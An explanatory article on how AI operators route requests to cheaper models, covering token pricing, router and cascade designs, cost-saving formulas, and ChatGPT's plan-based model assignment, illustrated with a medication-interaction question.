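# When cost pressure sends low-priority cases to cheaper, less careful AI processing

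## What does it mean to route a case to cheaper AI processing?

Operators of AI systems, the companies and public bodies that use AI to handle other people's requests, rarely process every request the same way. A capable model costs many times more to run than a small one, extra computation and checks add to that cost, and a few minutes of a human reviewer's time usually cost more than all of these combined. Operators therefore reserve the more expensive processing for some requests and use something cheaper for the rest, usually with a rule or a program deciding which requests get which. Chatbot companies do this, as do insurers, welfare offices, hospitals and social media platforms that use AI to process claims, applications, messages and posts.

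A user on a chatbot's free plan might type "can i take ibuprofen with my lithium". Lithium is a treatment for bipolar disorder. Ibuprofen, an over-the-counter painkiller, can raise the level of lithium in the blood, sometimes enough to cause poisoning. It's impossible to tell from the message alone whether the user is just curious or took the tablets an hour ago and has started to shake.

### Four choices behind one answer

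The operator first chooses a model, usually long before the user types anything. AI companies sell their models in sizes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three: Sol, the flagship; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the fast and cheap one. Later generations kept the names. Among the models an operator can choose between, from any company, the more capable one is the strong model and the less capable one is the cheap model. These terms are relative. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with its earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price, so a cheap model can match what was recently a strong one. Since October, most paying ChatGPT users' chats have gone to GPT-6 Sol, and free users' chats have gone to GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), which is where the lithium question goes.

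The amount of computation can also vary. The same model can answer immediately, or it can first generate working text, which the industry calls reasoning. More reasoning tends to help on hard questions. In August, OpenAI gave free users a Think button that allows Luna more time (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). But users have to press it, and those who think their question is simple have no reason to.

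The operator also decides which safety checks to run. A safety check is a filter, a monitor, a specially trained response or a human review meant to catch harmful outputs or people in danger. Some checks are trained into the model, and others run outside it. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* lists several layers for GPT-5.6, mainly against hackers: the model's own refusals, real-time checks while it writes, and review signals attached to the account. For the lithium question, a useful check would detect a possible poisoning. Checks also cost money, since one that uses a model adds another request.

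The last factor is whether a human reviews the case. On a consumer chatbot, no one reads the answer before the user does. A hospital that built a medication helpline on the same model could send every question about lithium to a pharmacist, but it would have to pay for the pharmacist's time.

Lighter processing means using a cheaper model, less computation, fewer automated checks, no human review, or any combination of these. Escalation means moving a case to a stronger model or a human. A router is a program that picks the model before any answer is generated. A cascade runs the cheaper model first and escalates the request if the answer looks unreliable.

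Making people wait is another way to save money. OpenAI charges 40% less than its standard price for some models, including Luna, when background requests can wait up to eight hours. The model is the same and the answer is no less careful, but the saving would not justify the delay for someone who has already taken the tablets.

### What the difference costs

Running a trained model on a request is called inference, and the inference cost is what the operator pays for it. The usual unit is the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price page of the company behind the Claude models, puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. Companies quote prices per million tokens and charge separately for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes, including the reasoning). The cost of a request is then

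cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price),

with a discount for input that the system has recently processed and stored.

OpenAI's developer price page listed GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Sol therefore costs 20 times as much as Luna for both input and output. Suppose the chatbot gives the model 1,000 tokens to read (the question, the operator's standing instructions, and some earlier conversation) and the answer is 400 tokens, or about 300 words. The last column adds 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

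| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Quick answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 0.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.03 cents | 0.23 cents |

Running Luna with long reasoning costs less than half as much as running Sol without it. An operator who wants better answers for little money can therefore have the cheaper model reason longer instead of using the stronger one.

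The price gap remained after OpenAI released a new model. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reported the arrival of GPT-6.2 Sol in late November, and OpenAI's price list from that month, *Flagship models*, has it at the same $2 and $10. The list shows Luna only at a discounted rate called Flex, at which input costs 5 cents for Luna and $1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, again a ratio of twenty to one. OpenAI's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40 at the standard rate, which would make it eighty times as expensive as Luna if Luna's standard price has not changed.

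These are list prices. A hospital or an insurer that buys from OpenAI pays roughly these prices for inference, minus any negotiated discount. OpenAI does not publish its own cost of answering a ChatGPT user, so the true cost ratio between its two models could be higher or lower than twenty.

### Four grounds for ranking a case low

A priority score is any number or rule that an operator uses to rank cases for careful treatment. A low-priority case is one that the score or the price plan ranks low. There are four common grounds for ranking a case low, and people who argue about AI rationing often switch between them without noticing.

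The simplest reason to route a case to cheaper processing is that the user pays little. The lithium question went to Luna for this reason, and would have gone there regardless of its content.

A request may also go to a cheaper model because it looks easy. Anthropic advises developers to choose its small model Haiku for simple tasks and the larger Opus for the most complex reasoning. This is sound engineering advice, but it relies on a person or program being able to tell simple tasks from ones that only look simple.

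A third reason to route a case to cheaper processing is that its risk looks small. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said that it had strengthened protections for "higher-risk activity". This is sensible, but any operator who concentrates checks where the danger seems greatest will have fewer left for cases where it seems slight.

A case can also be worth little to the operator. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the cheap model as designed for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads", and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists sorting customer messages as an example of work that low prices make economical. A company with a million messages to sort will not spend much on any one of them, even though some may come from people in serious trouble.

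These four measures of priority pick out different cases. When a subscriber on an expensive plan asks for a limerick about a cat, the request ranks high by payment but low by difficulty and risk. When a student on a free plan pastes in a hard proof, the request ranks low by payment and high by difficulty, and only homework is at stake. A $90 claim for an asthma inhaler is worth little to an insurer because a careful review would cost more than the claim, but the policy wording may be complicated and the patient may be unable to pay for the inhaler without the money.

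The lithium question may be urgent, but it ranks low by payment, since it is free, and low by value to the operator. It also looks easy, because it is seven words long and a leaflet could answer it. Only a risk score could move it out of the cheap tier, and only if whoever built the score had thought of drug interactions. A filter for weapons, hacking or talk of suicide would not flag it.

The grounds for routing a case to cheaper processing also fail in different ways. "Looks easy" and "looks low-risk" are predictions about the case, so an operator can test them against what happened and improve them. Payment and commercial value are facts about the operator's business. Even when accurate, they don't indicate what the person needs, and better measurement will not fix that. Once an operator blends several grounds into one score, someone who later sees only the score cannot tell which of them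 put the case at the bottom.

### Why prices fall and the pressure stays

Prices per token have dropped fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting Luna's price by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, as customers seemed much more interested in price and cheap Chinese models put pressure on American companies. Gangwar's *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* (2026) reports that the GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna came out two months later, 50% cheaper than their predecessors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's new top model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50. These cuts raise the question of why anyone would still sort requests.

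Operators compare models with each other, and the cheap ones have become cheaper faster. In June, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and Luna cost about $1, working back from the July cut. That cut left Sol's price unchanged, so Sol went from about five times Luna's price to twenty-five times. By September, the saving from using Luna had shrunk from $4.80 per million input tokens to $1.90. This eased the pressure on any single request, but the total saving remains large because there are so many requests.

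OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT every week, across all plans, and in August it promised free users unlimited text chats. Free users pay no subscription, so no fee offsets the cost of each extra message. Real users ask more than one question a week, but even if each of the billion asked just one like the one in the table, quick answers would cost $6 million a week from Sol or $300,000 from Luna at list prices.

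More reasoning can also offset the price cuts. It doesn't change the price per token, but it can increase the number of tokens and therefore the total cost, as OpenAI notes on its rate card for business customers. In the table, 4,000 tokens of reasoning make an answer almost eight times as expensive, which would more than cancel an 80% price cut. Longer jobs use far more tokens. Anthropic's worked example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 70 cents, over a hundred times as much as the quick answer from Sol.

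Computing capacity is limited too. A chip that is busy with one user's long request cannot serve another's at the same time, and new data centers take time to build, so an operator may have to ration the strong model at busy hours even if it could afford to run it for everyone. Companies do not publish how full their machines are, so there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Their prices are indirect evidence that capacity runs short. OpenAI charges double for its Fast mode and, until the end of February 2027, triple for Ultrafast, and it gives discounts to customers who can wait. Sellers often price this way when demand exceeds capacity at peak times, though impatient customers would pay extra for speed even if it did not.

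Sorting requests by cost has become a business. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, an August report for Axios, calls routing "booming" and attributes this to worries about cost. The payments company Stripe had just agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, which gives customers access to about 400 models through one service and had 8 million users in May. Meta was reportedly building a rival. Customers of such services can set their own priorities, including cost, speed, performance and which providers they trust with their data. These figures show strong demand, but they don't measure the share of requests that a program sends to a weaker model, because OpenRouter users may have picked a cheap model by hand.

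### Assignment, results and harm

Three claims tend to blur together in arguments about cheap tiers, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Unequal assignment* is the claim that some people or cases get lighter processing than others. Documents can prove it, as OpenAI's release notes do for ChatGPT in a sentence about who gets Sol and who gets Luna. For an insurer or a welfare office, the proof may be in internal rules that outsiders never see.

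*Unequal results* is the claim that people in the cheaper tier get worse answers or decisions because of it. Testing this requires running the same cases through both kinds of processing and comparing the results. OpenAI ran a version of this comparison using questions about money, medicine and law that called for factual detail. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers containing a factual mistake than the older GPT-5.5 Instant did, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer, so Luna made such errors about a fifth more often than Sol. The absolute gap depends on the old model's error rate, which OpenAI did not give. It would be 6 answers in a thousand if the old model erred in 10% of answers, and 30 in a thousand if it erred in half of them. OpenAI was also testing its own models, and an average over three fields doesn't show how either model does on a specific topic such as drug interactions.

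The same figures show that a free user can get the weaker of two models and still get more accurate answers than GPT-5.5 Instant gave. There are two fair descriptions of the August change. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* summed it up as more chats but a weaker model, while OpenAI presented it as wider access to its latest models.

*Harm* means that somebody ended up worse off. Suppose Luna tells the user that ibuprofen is fine with food, while Sol would have asked about symptoms and warned against it. The result is unequal, but it does no harm if the user reads the warning on the packet and takes nothing. If the user takes the tablets and falls ill, the cheaper processing helped cause that harm. If Sol would have given the same bad answer, the sorting would not be to blame, because the user would have fallen ill either way.

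The size of the harm also depends on the comparison. This user missed a warning that Sol's answer included. Compared with having no chatbot, the loss depends on whether the user would have rung a pharmacist, searched the web, or taken the tablets without asking anyone.

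## How does a router decide which cases get the strong model?

ChatGPT's free users get Luna because of their plan, so no program has to look at the question first. Many operators have no price plans to sort users by. Suppose the hospital with the medication helpline can afford Sol for only a small share of its questions and wants Luna to answer the rest. A router has to pick which questions go to Sol before either model has answered them.

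The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) sorts router designs by when the router decides, what information it uses, and how it computes the decision. Besides the request, a router may use facts about the available models, such as price and speed. The computation can be a one-line rule or a trained model that keeps adjusting to feedback, and operators typically combine several methods.

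### Rules written by hand

The simplest router is a list of rules, such as sending short messages to Luna and messages containing code to Sol. Rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone who reads them can see why a request went where it did. They fail when they measure something that has little to do with difficulty, and message length is a common example. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) contrasts "Is this contract valid?", which is four words long but may need legal expertise, with a request to extract every email address from a document, which is easy even when the document is long.

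A length rule would send the seven-word question about ibuprofen and lithium to the cheap model. The hospital could add a rule that sends every message containing "lithium" to Sol. But a patient who writes "is nurofen ok with priadel", using brand names for the same two drugs, would still get Luna unless the rule also listed those names.

More advanced routers still use hand-written rules because such rules are a simple way to account for stakes, which a difficulty estimate doesn't capture. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, most production systems have a fixed rule that sends certain kinds of request, such as medical, legal, financial and security questions, to the strongest model regardless of how easy they look. The researchers give no count to support "most".

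### Predicting whether the cheap model will do

Other routers learn from examples. The operator sends a sample of requests to both models, grades the answers, and trains a small program called a classifier to predict the grades from the text of each request. For each new request, the classifier estimates the probability that the cheap model's answer will be good enough. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the request goes to the strong model. The operator can raise the threshold to get better answers or lower it to save money.

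Hybrid LLM, which Ding and colleagues published in 2024, is the classic example. Its classifier predicted whether a small model's answer would match a large model's on an automatic quality score. A router can safely send fewer requests to the small model when the gap in quality between the two models is wider. Elbakoury and colleagues report that when Hybrid LLM sent 40% of requests to the small model, average quality did not drop if the two models were the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. It fell by 2.9% with the larger Llama and GPT-3.5, and by 10.3% with FLAN-T5, a much smaller model, and the larger Llama.

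RouteLLM, also from 2024, trained its router on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Moslem and Kelleher note that adding comparisons made by a language model improved the router substantially. The tests used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap one. At a setting that recovered half of the quality gap between the two, the router kept about 95% of GPT-4's score on a set of conversational questions and reportedly cut costs by a factor of 3.66. On school mathematics problems, it kept 87% and cut costs by a factor of only about 1.5. Votes are also limited as training data for a medical helpline, because a voter who doesn't know that ibuprofen interacts with lithium may prefer the friendlier answer.

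Training data can also mislead a classifier because models answer the same question differently on different tries, and many datasets record only one try. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a request that a small model gets right 60% of the time and a mid-sized model gets right 90% of the time. If the operator requires 85%, only the mid-sized model is adequate. But if the label goes to the cheapest model that succeeded on a single try, the small model gets the label 60% of the time, and the classifier learns that it is the right choice.

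Live records have a different gap, because each past request has an answer only from the model that handled it. If the helpline sends everything that looks easy to Luna, it will have no record of how Sol would have answered those patients, so the router's mistakes on them can go unnoticed. Moslem and Kelleher describe statistical methods that partly correct for this. The operator can also pay to run a random sample of requests through both models, which uses up some of the saving.

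Running the classifier is cheap. RouteLLM's most expensive version added at most about 0.4% to the cost of a GPT-4 answer. Newer classifiers are also fast. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes Clef, a model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Its two sizes take a median of 209 and 39 milliseconds.

### Asking a language model to judge

An operator with no graded examples can ask a small language model to sort requests by difficulty. The instructions might define easy requests as those involving extraction or formatting, and hard ones as those involving complex reasoning, conflicting evidence or high-risk advice. They might then ask the model to label each request easy or hard and rate its risk. Setup takes an afternoon, and the operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph of instructions.

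The judge has to identify hard requests. Nothing in the wording of the lithium question marks it as high-risk, so identifying the risk takes some knowledge of the drugs. If the hospital used Luna both to judge requests and to answer them, a gap in Luna's knowledge of drug interactions could lead it to label the question easy and then answer it badly. Elbakoury and colleagues say this is why operators typically put fixed rules on top of the judge, so that a wrong label can't downgrade a request in a protected category.

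### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade avoids some of this guesswork by checking a model's answer before accepting it. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2023, introduced the design for commercial models. The system sent each request to one model, scored the answer with a small trained program, and either accepted it or moved on to the next model. On one dataset, HEADLINES, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. The paper reported savings of up to 98%.

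Every request in a cascade pays for the cheap model, and those that escalate pay for the strong one as well. If the checker accepts a share *a* of the cheap model's answers, the average cost per request is

cost of cheap model + (1 − *a*) × cost of strong model,

plus whatever the checker costs. This is less than the cost of always using the strong model when *a* is larger than the cheap model's cost divided by the strong model's. Sol costs twenty times as much as Luna, so a cascade of the two would break even if the checker accepted just 5% of Luna's answers. Escalated users also wait for two answers instead of one.

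A good checker can make the combination better than either model. Suppose two models are each right half the time, independently, and the checker always detects a wrong answer. The first model answers half of the requests correctly and the second gets half of the remainder right, for a total of 75%. A router that picked between these two models at random would be right 50% of the time.

Real checkers make mistakes, and the worst one here is accepting a wrong answer. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a model that reads invoices. A checker can confirm that the date is a date and the total is a number but miss a wrong account number. On the helpline, Luna might reply clearly and confidently that ibuprofen is fine with food. A checker that looks for fluent, relevant answers would accept this, and the cascade would stop there.

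Moslem and Kelleher report that production systems often combine routing and cascading. In the general form, the program chooses at each step between returning the best answer it has and paying for another model. It should pay when the expected improvement, given everything it has seen so far, is worth more than the extra cost. A router makes this decision once, based only on the request, while a cascade repeats it after each answer.

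### What the router tries to optimise

Researchers usually write the operator's goal as an optimisation problem:

minimise E[c(x, m(x))] subject to E[q(x, m(x))] ≥ Q_min.

Here x is a request, m(x) is the model the router picks for it, c is the cost, q is the quality of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over all requests. Q_min is the lowest average quality the operator will accept.

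The best solution ranks requests by how much quality the strong model would add per extra dollar, then upgrades them from the top of the list until average quality reaches Q_min. This can select different requests than upgrading every one where the cheap model falls below a fixed standard. Suppose the strong model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one kind of request and from 0.81 to 1.00 on another, at the same extra cost. Ranking by improvement upgrades the second kind first, while a fixed standard of 0.80 upgrades only the first kind and gains just 0.01 per request.

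A quality target that sounds strict can allow many more errors. If the strong model is right 99% of the time and the operator asks for 95% of that accuracy, the routed system only has to be right about 94% of the time, so the error rate can rise from 1% to almost 6%.

The formula also has no term for stakes. If graders mark answers simply as right or wrong, a limerick that doesn't rhyme and a missed warning about lithium lower the average by the same amount. An operator can fix this by giving dangerous errors more weight in q, but somebody has to decide which errors are dangerous and how much they should count. Because the target is an average, a router can also meet it while giving a small group much worse answers, as long as everyone else's are good.

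### How much routing saves

Let φ be the share of requests that go to the strong model, and let c_S and c_C be the cost per request of the strong and cheap models. The average cost with routing is φc_S + (1 − φ)c_C. Without routing, every request costs c_S. Dividing the second by the first tells the operator how many times cheaper routing is:

R = c_S / (φc_S + (1 − φ)c_C).

Writing ρ for the price ratio c_S / c_C and dividing the top and bottom by c_C gives

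R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

If the strong model costs 25 times as much and gets 5% of requests, R = 25 / (1.25 + 0.95), or about 11.4. R can never be larger than ρ, and it falls quickly as more requests go to the strong model.

| Share sent to the strong model | Times cheaper than always using it (ρ = 25) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9 |
| 5% | 11.4 |
| 20% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

These figures are based on requests of equal length, but hard requests are often longer. In a set of 100 requests, 98 might use one unit of text each and go to the cheap model, while the other two use 100 units each and go to the strong model. If the strong model costs 1 per unit, using it for everything would cost 98 + 200 = 298. The cheap model costs 1/25 as much per unit, so with routing the short requests cost 98 / 25, or about 4, and the long ones still cost 200. The total is about 204, which makes the whole set about 1.5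 times cheaper, compared with 16.9 times under the simple formula.

In this example, the two long requests account for 98% of what the operator still pays. The operator can save much more only by moving them to the cheap model too, even though the router classified them as needing the strong one.

Vendors of real products often claim cost reductions closer to 1.5-fold than 11-fold. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software developers from The Pragmatic Engineer, found that prices differed by 10 to 20 times between models, but that routing companies claimed savings of only 20–25% and around 30%. If all requests were the same length and the price ratio were 20, a 30% saving would mean that about 68% of requests still went to the expensive model. Savings could also be this small if the expensive model received longer requests, or if the routers chose between models closer in price.

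LiteLLM, a company whose software connects applications to many different models, reports larger savings in its *Auto Router cost quality benchmark*. On 220 prompts, its router cost 40.4% less than always using Claude Opus 5 and kept 97.1% of the quality, but the failure rate rose by about half, from 5.5% to 8.2%. On a larger set of 8,399 queries, the router saved 74.5% but kept only 87.3% of the quality. LiteLLM was testing its own product, though it has little reason to exaggerate the loss of quality.

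### Honest probabilities can still be useless

A router is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the cheap model succeeds. For example, the cheap model should succeed on about 90% of the requests where the router gives it a 90% chance. Discrimination is the ability to tell which requests the cheap model will get right and which it will get wrong. A router needs discrimination to save money without losing quality, and calibration does not provide it.

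Elbakoury and colleagues illustrate this with a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, a strong model that is right 99% of the time, and requests that all look the same to the router. The router predicts 90% for every request, which is perfectly calibrated. But it can't tell which tenth will fail, so it might as well pick at random. If the operator wants 98% of answers to be right, the share φ that goes to the strong model must satisfy

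0.90(1 − φ) + 0.99φ = 0.98,

which gives φ = 8/9, or about 89%. With a price ratio of 25, the router makes the service only 1.12 times cheaper.

Now suppose the router could identify exactly which requests the cheap model would fail, and that the strong model correctly handles every request the cheap model does, plus nine of every ten it fails. Sending the right 8% of requests to the strong model would be enough to reach 98%, and the service would be about 8.6 times cheaper. The models and prices are the same in both cases.

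An operator can test whether a router recognizes which requests need the strong model by comparing it with a version that spends the same amount but assigns requests at random. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* did this with three of Google's Gemini models. A router that compared the meaning of requests did significantly better than the random version, but one that scored complexity with hand-written rules did not. Both saved about 58%, so an operator could not have told them apart by cost alone, but the first got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the second got 71.

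A router's overall accuracy can mislead too. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones. The router sends 70 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones to a cheap model that can answer only easy requests, and everything else to a strong model that is always right. The router sorts 80% of requests correctly and 90% of users get a correct answer, but half of the people with hard requests get a wrong one.

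### Routers that spend too much

Routers can send too many requests to the strong model when their spending limit is high, although the worry about cheap tiers is that they will send too few. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers on RouterBench, a dataset of stored answers and costs from 11 models, which lets researchers check what every model would have done with each request. As they gradually raised the limit on spending per request, several routers ended up sending nearly everything to GPT-4, the strongest model in the set. An ideal router that knew the results in advance, and picked the cheapest model among the best, used GPT-4 for less than 20% of requests.

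For 94.7% of the RouterBench requests, at least two models at different prices did equally well, so a router often has to break a tie. When Lai and colleagues simulated this with random scores, the expensive model was chosen half the time, but that rose to 79% when they added a small bonus for models that were generally more capable. Trained routers learn a similar bonus, because a model that does well on average starts with a higher score on every request. The researchers built a router that chooses the cheaper model when the expected quality is about the same, and it cut costs while keeping performance competitive.

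These results are reassuring for users of services with generous budgets, because a router that sends almost everything to the strong model rarely leaves a hard request with a weak one. The GPT-4 figures come from models several generations old, but newer models alone would not remove the bias, because it comes from how routers learn to score models.

When the spending limit is below the strong model's price, the router cannot use that model for any request, however hard. An operator can most easily stop a router from overusing the strong model by lowering that limit, but doing so also takes the model away from hard requests.

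Commercial tools also make overspending easier to see. In September, Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) announced a dashboard that highlights requests that a cheaper model might have handled. It described no matching view for requests that needed a stronger one. This makes commercial sense because the dashboard can calculate the cost of an unnecessary call to Sol from the bill, but someone has to check Luna's answers to find the bad ones.

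### Keeping track of stakes in a long conversation

Cloudflare's own router uses the same signals. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), published on September 30, introduced a classifier that weighs the expected quality of an answer against its cost. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and how much it depends on context. Scoring stakes separately improves on routers that consider only difficulty, and it could get the lithium question sent to the strong model.

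In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router cost a third as much as always using Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. How bad this is depends on how often Opus succeeded. If Opus succeeded 95% of the time, the router would fail three times as often, at 15% instead of 5%. If Opus succeeded 60% of the time, failures would rise by a quarter, from 40% to 50%. The stakes score is supposed to confine the extra failures to low-stakes requests, but a single success rate doesn't show whether it did.

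InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how stakes carry over in a long session. A patient might mention lithium in the first message, chat about sleep for a while, and then ask "what's good for a sore knee?" The question looks trivial on its own, but it is risky given the earlier mention of lithium.

Vendors handle long conversations in different ways. TrueFoundry, which sells a similar gateway, scores every message but only lets a conversation move up to a stronger model. If the first message about lithium went to the strong model, the question about the knee would go there too. LiteLLM's *Auto Router more routing configurations* describes a setting that scores new requests from the user and skips the follow-up steps. This saves work, but a danger that emerges partway through a task may not trigger a new decision.

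If the operator switches models in the middle of a conversation, it also loses the discount on recently processed text, because the new model has to read the whole conversation at full price. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tests its router in live experiments with users partly because tests on stored questions leave out this cost. Bringing in a stronger model costs more as the conversation gets longer, so the operator has more reason to stay with the model that started it.

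A rule that only moves conversations up to the stronger model still needs a single message that looks serious enough to trigger it. Suppose the patient mentions lithium in one message, says in another that they have been vomiting since yesterday, and asks about ibuprofen in a third. Ibuprofen raises lithium levels, and vomiting can cause dehydration, which raises them further, so the combination is much more dangerous than any one message appears. To catch it, the classifier would have to reread the whole conversation each time, which takes more compute with every message.

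## Which customers do AI companies serve with their cheaper models?

ChatGPT offers the best-documented case of a company dividing its customers between models. OpenAI first used a router to assign a model based on each question, and now assigns models based on the customer's plan.

### The router that free users lost

OpenAI launched the router with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast, cheap model and a slower, more capable one that reasoned before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI wanted to replace a cluttered menu of models. Most users didn't know the models differed, and those who did often couldn't tell which one suited their question.

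Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. This is a large change in which models handled users' questions, but the figures don't measure how much better the answers were or how many of the questions moved to a stronger model needed it.

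On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, which cost $5 a month and was available only in certain regions. After that, their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the cheapest model of its generation, unless they picked Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

OpenAI said in its release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, that the change was meant "to maximize choice". It also told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, judging by their feedback, and that the router might return once the technology improved. A source familiar with the matter instead said that reasoning could take minutes and that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. The Decoder wrote that cost was probably also a factor. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was almost certainly counting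 on many free users not checking which model they had.

User choice is the least convincing of these reasons. OpenAI said in the release note that free users could "still" select Thinking, so the change gave them no new option. The change did spare them waits they had not asked for, but OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cut the reasoning short. The other two reasons are hard to separate, because a model that reasons for minutes is both slow and expensive. The claim about daily users comes from one unnamed source, and the claim about cost is an inference from OpenAI's finances.

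Leaving the stronger model in a menu probably made little difference to most people. Before the router, reasoning accounted for less than 1% of free use. If free users went back to their old habits in December, they lost at least six-sevenths of the reasoning they had been getting through the router. The loss may be smaller if some had learned to ask for it.

The removal also changed the grounds for ranking a free user's case low. In October 2025, a free user's question about ibuprofen and lithium could reach the stronger model if the router judged it hard. In January 2026, the wording of the question made no difference to the model that answered it. (The router had also been sending users who showed signs of distress to models meant to handle them, and that ended for free users too.)

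By the time Luna became the free default in August 2026, the stronger model was also gone from the free menu, and the new Think button runs on Luna too. 杨 notes in *OpenAI：免费版升级为GPT-5.6 Luna，付费版模型强化* that OpenAI had cut Luna's price a week earlier. The timing suggests that Luna had become cheap enough to run for OpenAI to stop limiting free text chats.

### Who gets which model now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page, sets out the models and levels of reasoning that come with each plan:

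| Plan | Ordinary chats | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | Luna with more time (Think) |
| Plus | Sol | Sol at Medium or High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | Sol | Sol up to Extra High, or GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra |

Which model people get does not depend simply on whether they pay. Go subscribers pay and still get Luna. A worker whose employer buys a Business plan can get Sol without paying personally, though the employer's administrator may restrict the choice of models.

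Subscribers can also lose access to a model partway through the week. When they reach a reasoning limit, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", according to its help page. When someone on the $200 Pro plan uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium. The switch depends on how much a person has already asked, so a question asked just after the limit gets lighter processing even if it is their most important one of the week.

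The model a user gets also depends on the product. The same page lists Terra, the middle model, for free and Go users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A free user can therefore have Terra fix a script and then get an answer from Luna about their medication. The stakes for the user don't explain this difference, though OpenAI may have good commercial reasons for it, such as winning over programmers.

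Both tiers have improved since the summer. The help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model, but according to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-6 Luna is available to free and Go users from October 8. According to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Luna and Sol were more accurate than their GPT-5.6 versions on almost every measure of factuality, including medical, legal and financial questions.

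Luna's answers also became much longer. On a set of health questions for clinicians, the average length rose 81%, from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. The new Luna costs developers half as much per token, so, counting only the visible text, an answer that long would be only about 9% cheaper than before. Longer answers are not always better, but OpenAI evidently did not use the whole price cut to make free answers cheaper to produce.

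In late November, paid plans again received a newer model. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) lists Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, but not Free or Go, as the plans that received GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary chat. OpenAI said the new version was better at following detailed instructions, searching the web and reading fine details in photographs, such as the text on a label. That last improvement could help someone who photographs a medicine packet instead of typing its name.

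### What free users gained

When The Decoder described the August change as restricting free users to a weaker model, OpenAI said this was "not accurate" because free users' capabilities had only grown. The reporter agreed that the free tier had improved but replied that its users no longer had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. The reporter added that many people don't realise this because they assume everyone gets the same ChatGPT.

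OpenAI's main evidence was the 62% drop in answers with factual errors compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the technical report that came with the release, explains that a language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. The researchers deliberately chose prompts likely to cause mistakes, so the results do not show how often Luna is wrong in everyday use.

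The report also gives results for two other sets of prompts, which the announcement left out. One represented ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and the other came from conversations in which users had flagged an error. On both, Luna reduced errors by roughly 30% and Sol by roughly 60%. For every 100 errors the old model made, Luna made about 70 and Sol about 40. Luna therefore made about 75% more errors than Sol on these prompts, compared with about 20% more on the medical, legal and financial prompts.

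This pattern is better for free users than the reverse would have been, since the gap between the models was narrowest where mistakes are most likely to do serious harm. But the 62% figure makes Luna look closer to Sol than it was on the other two sets.

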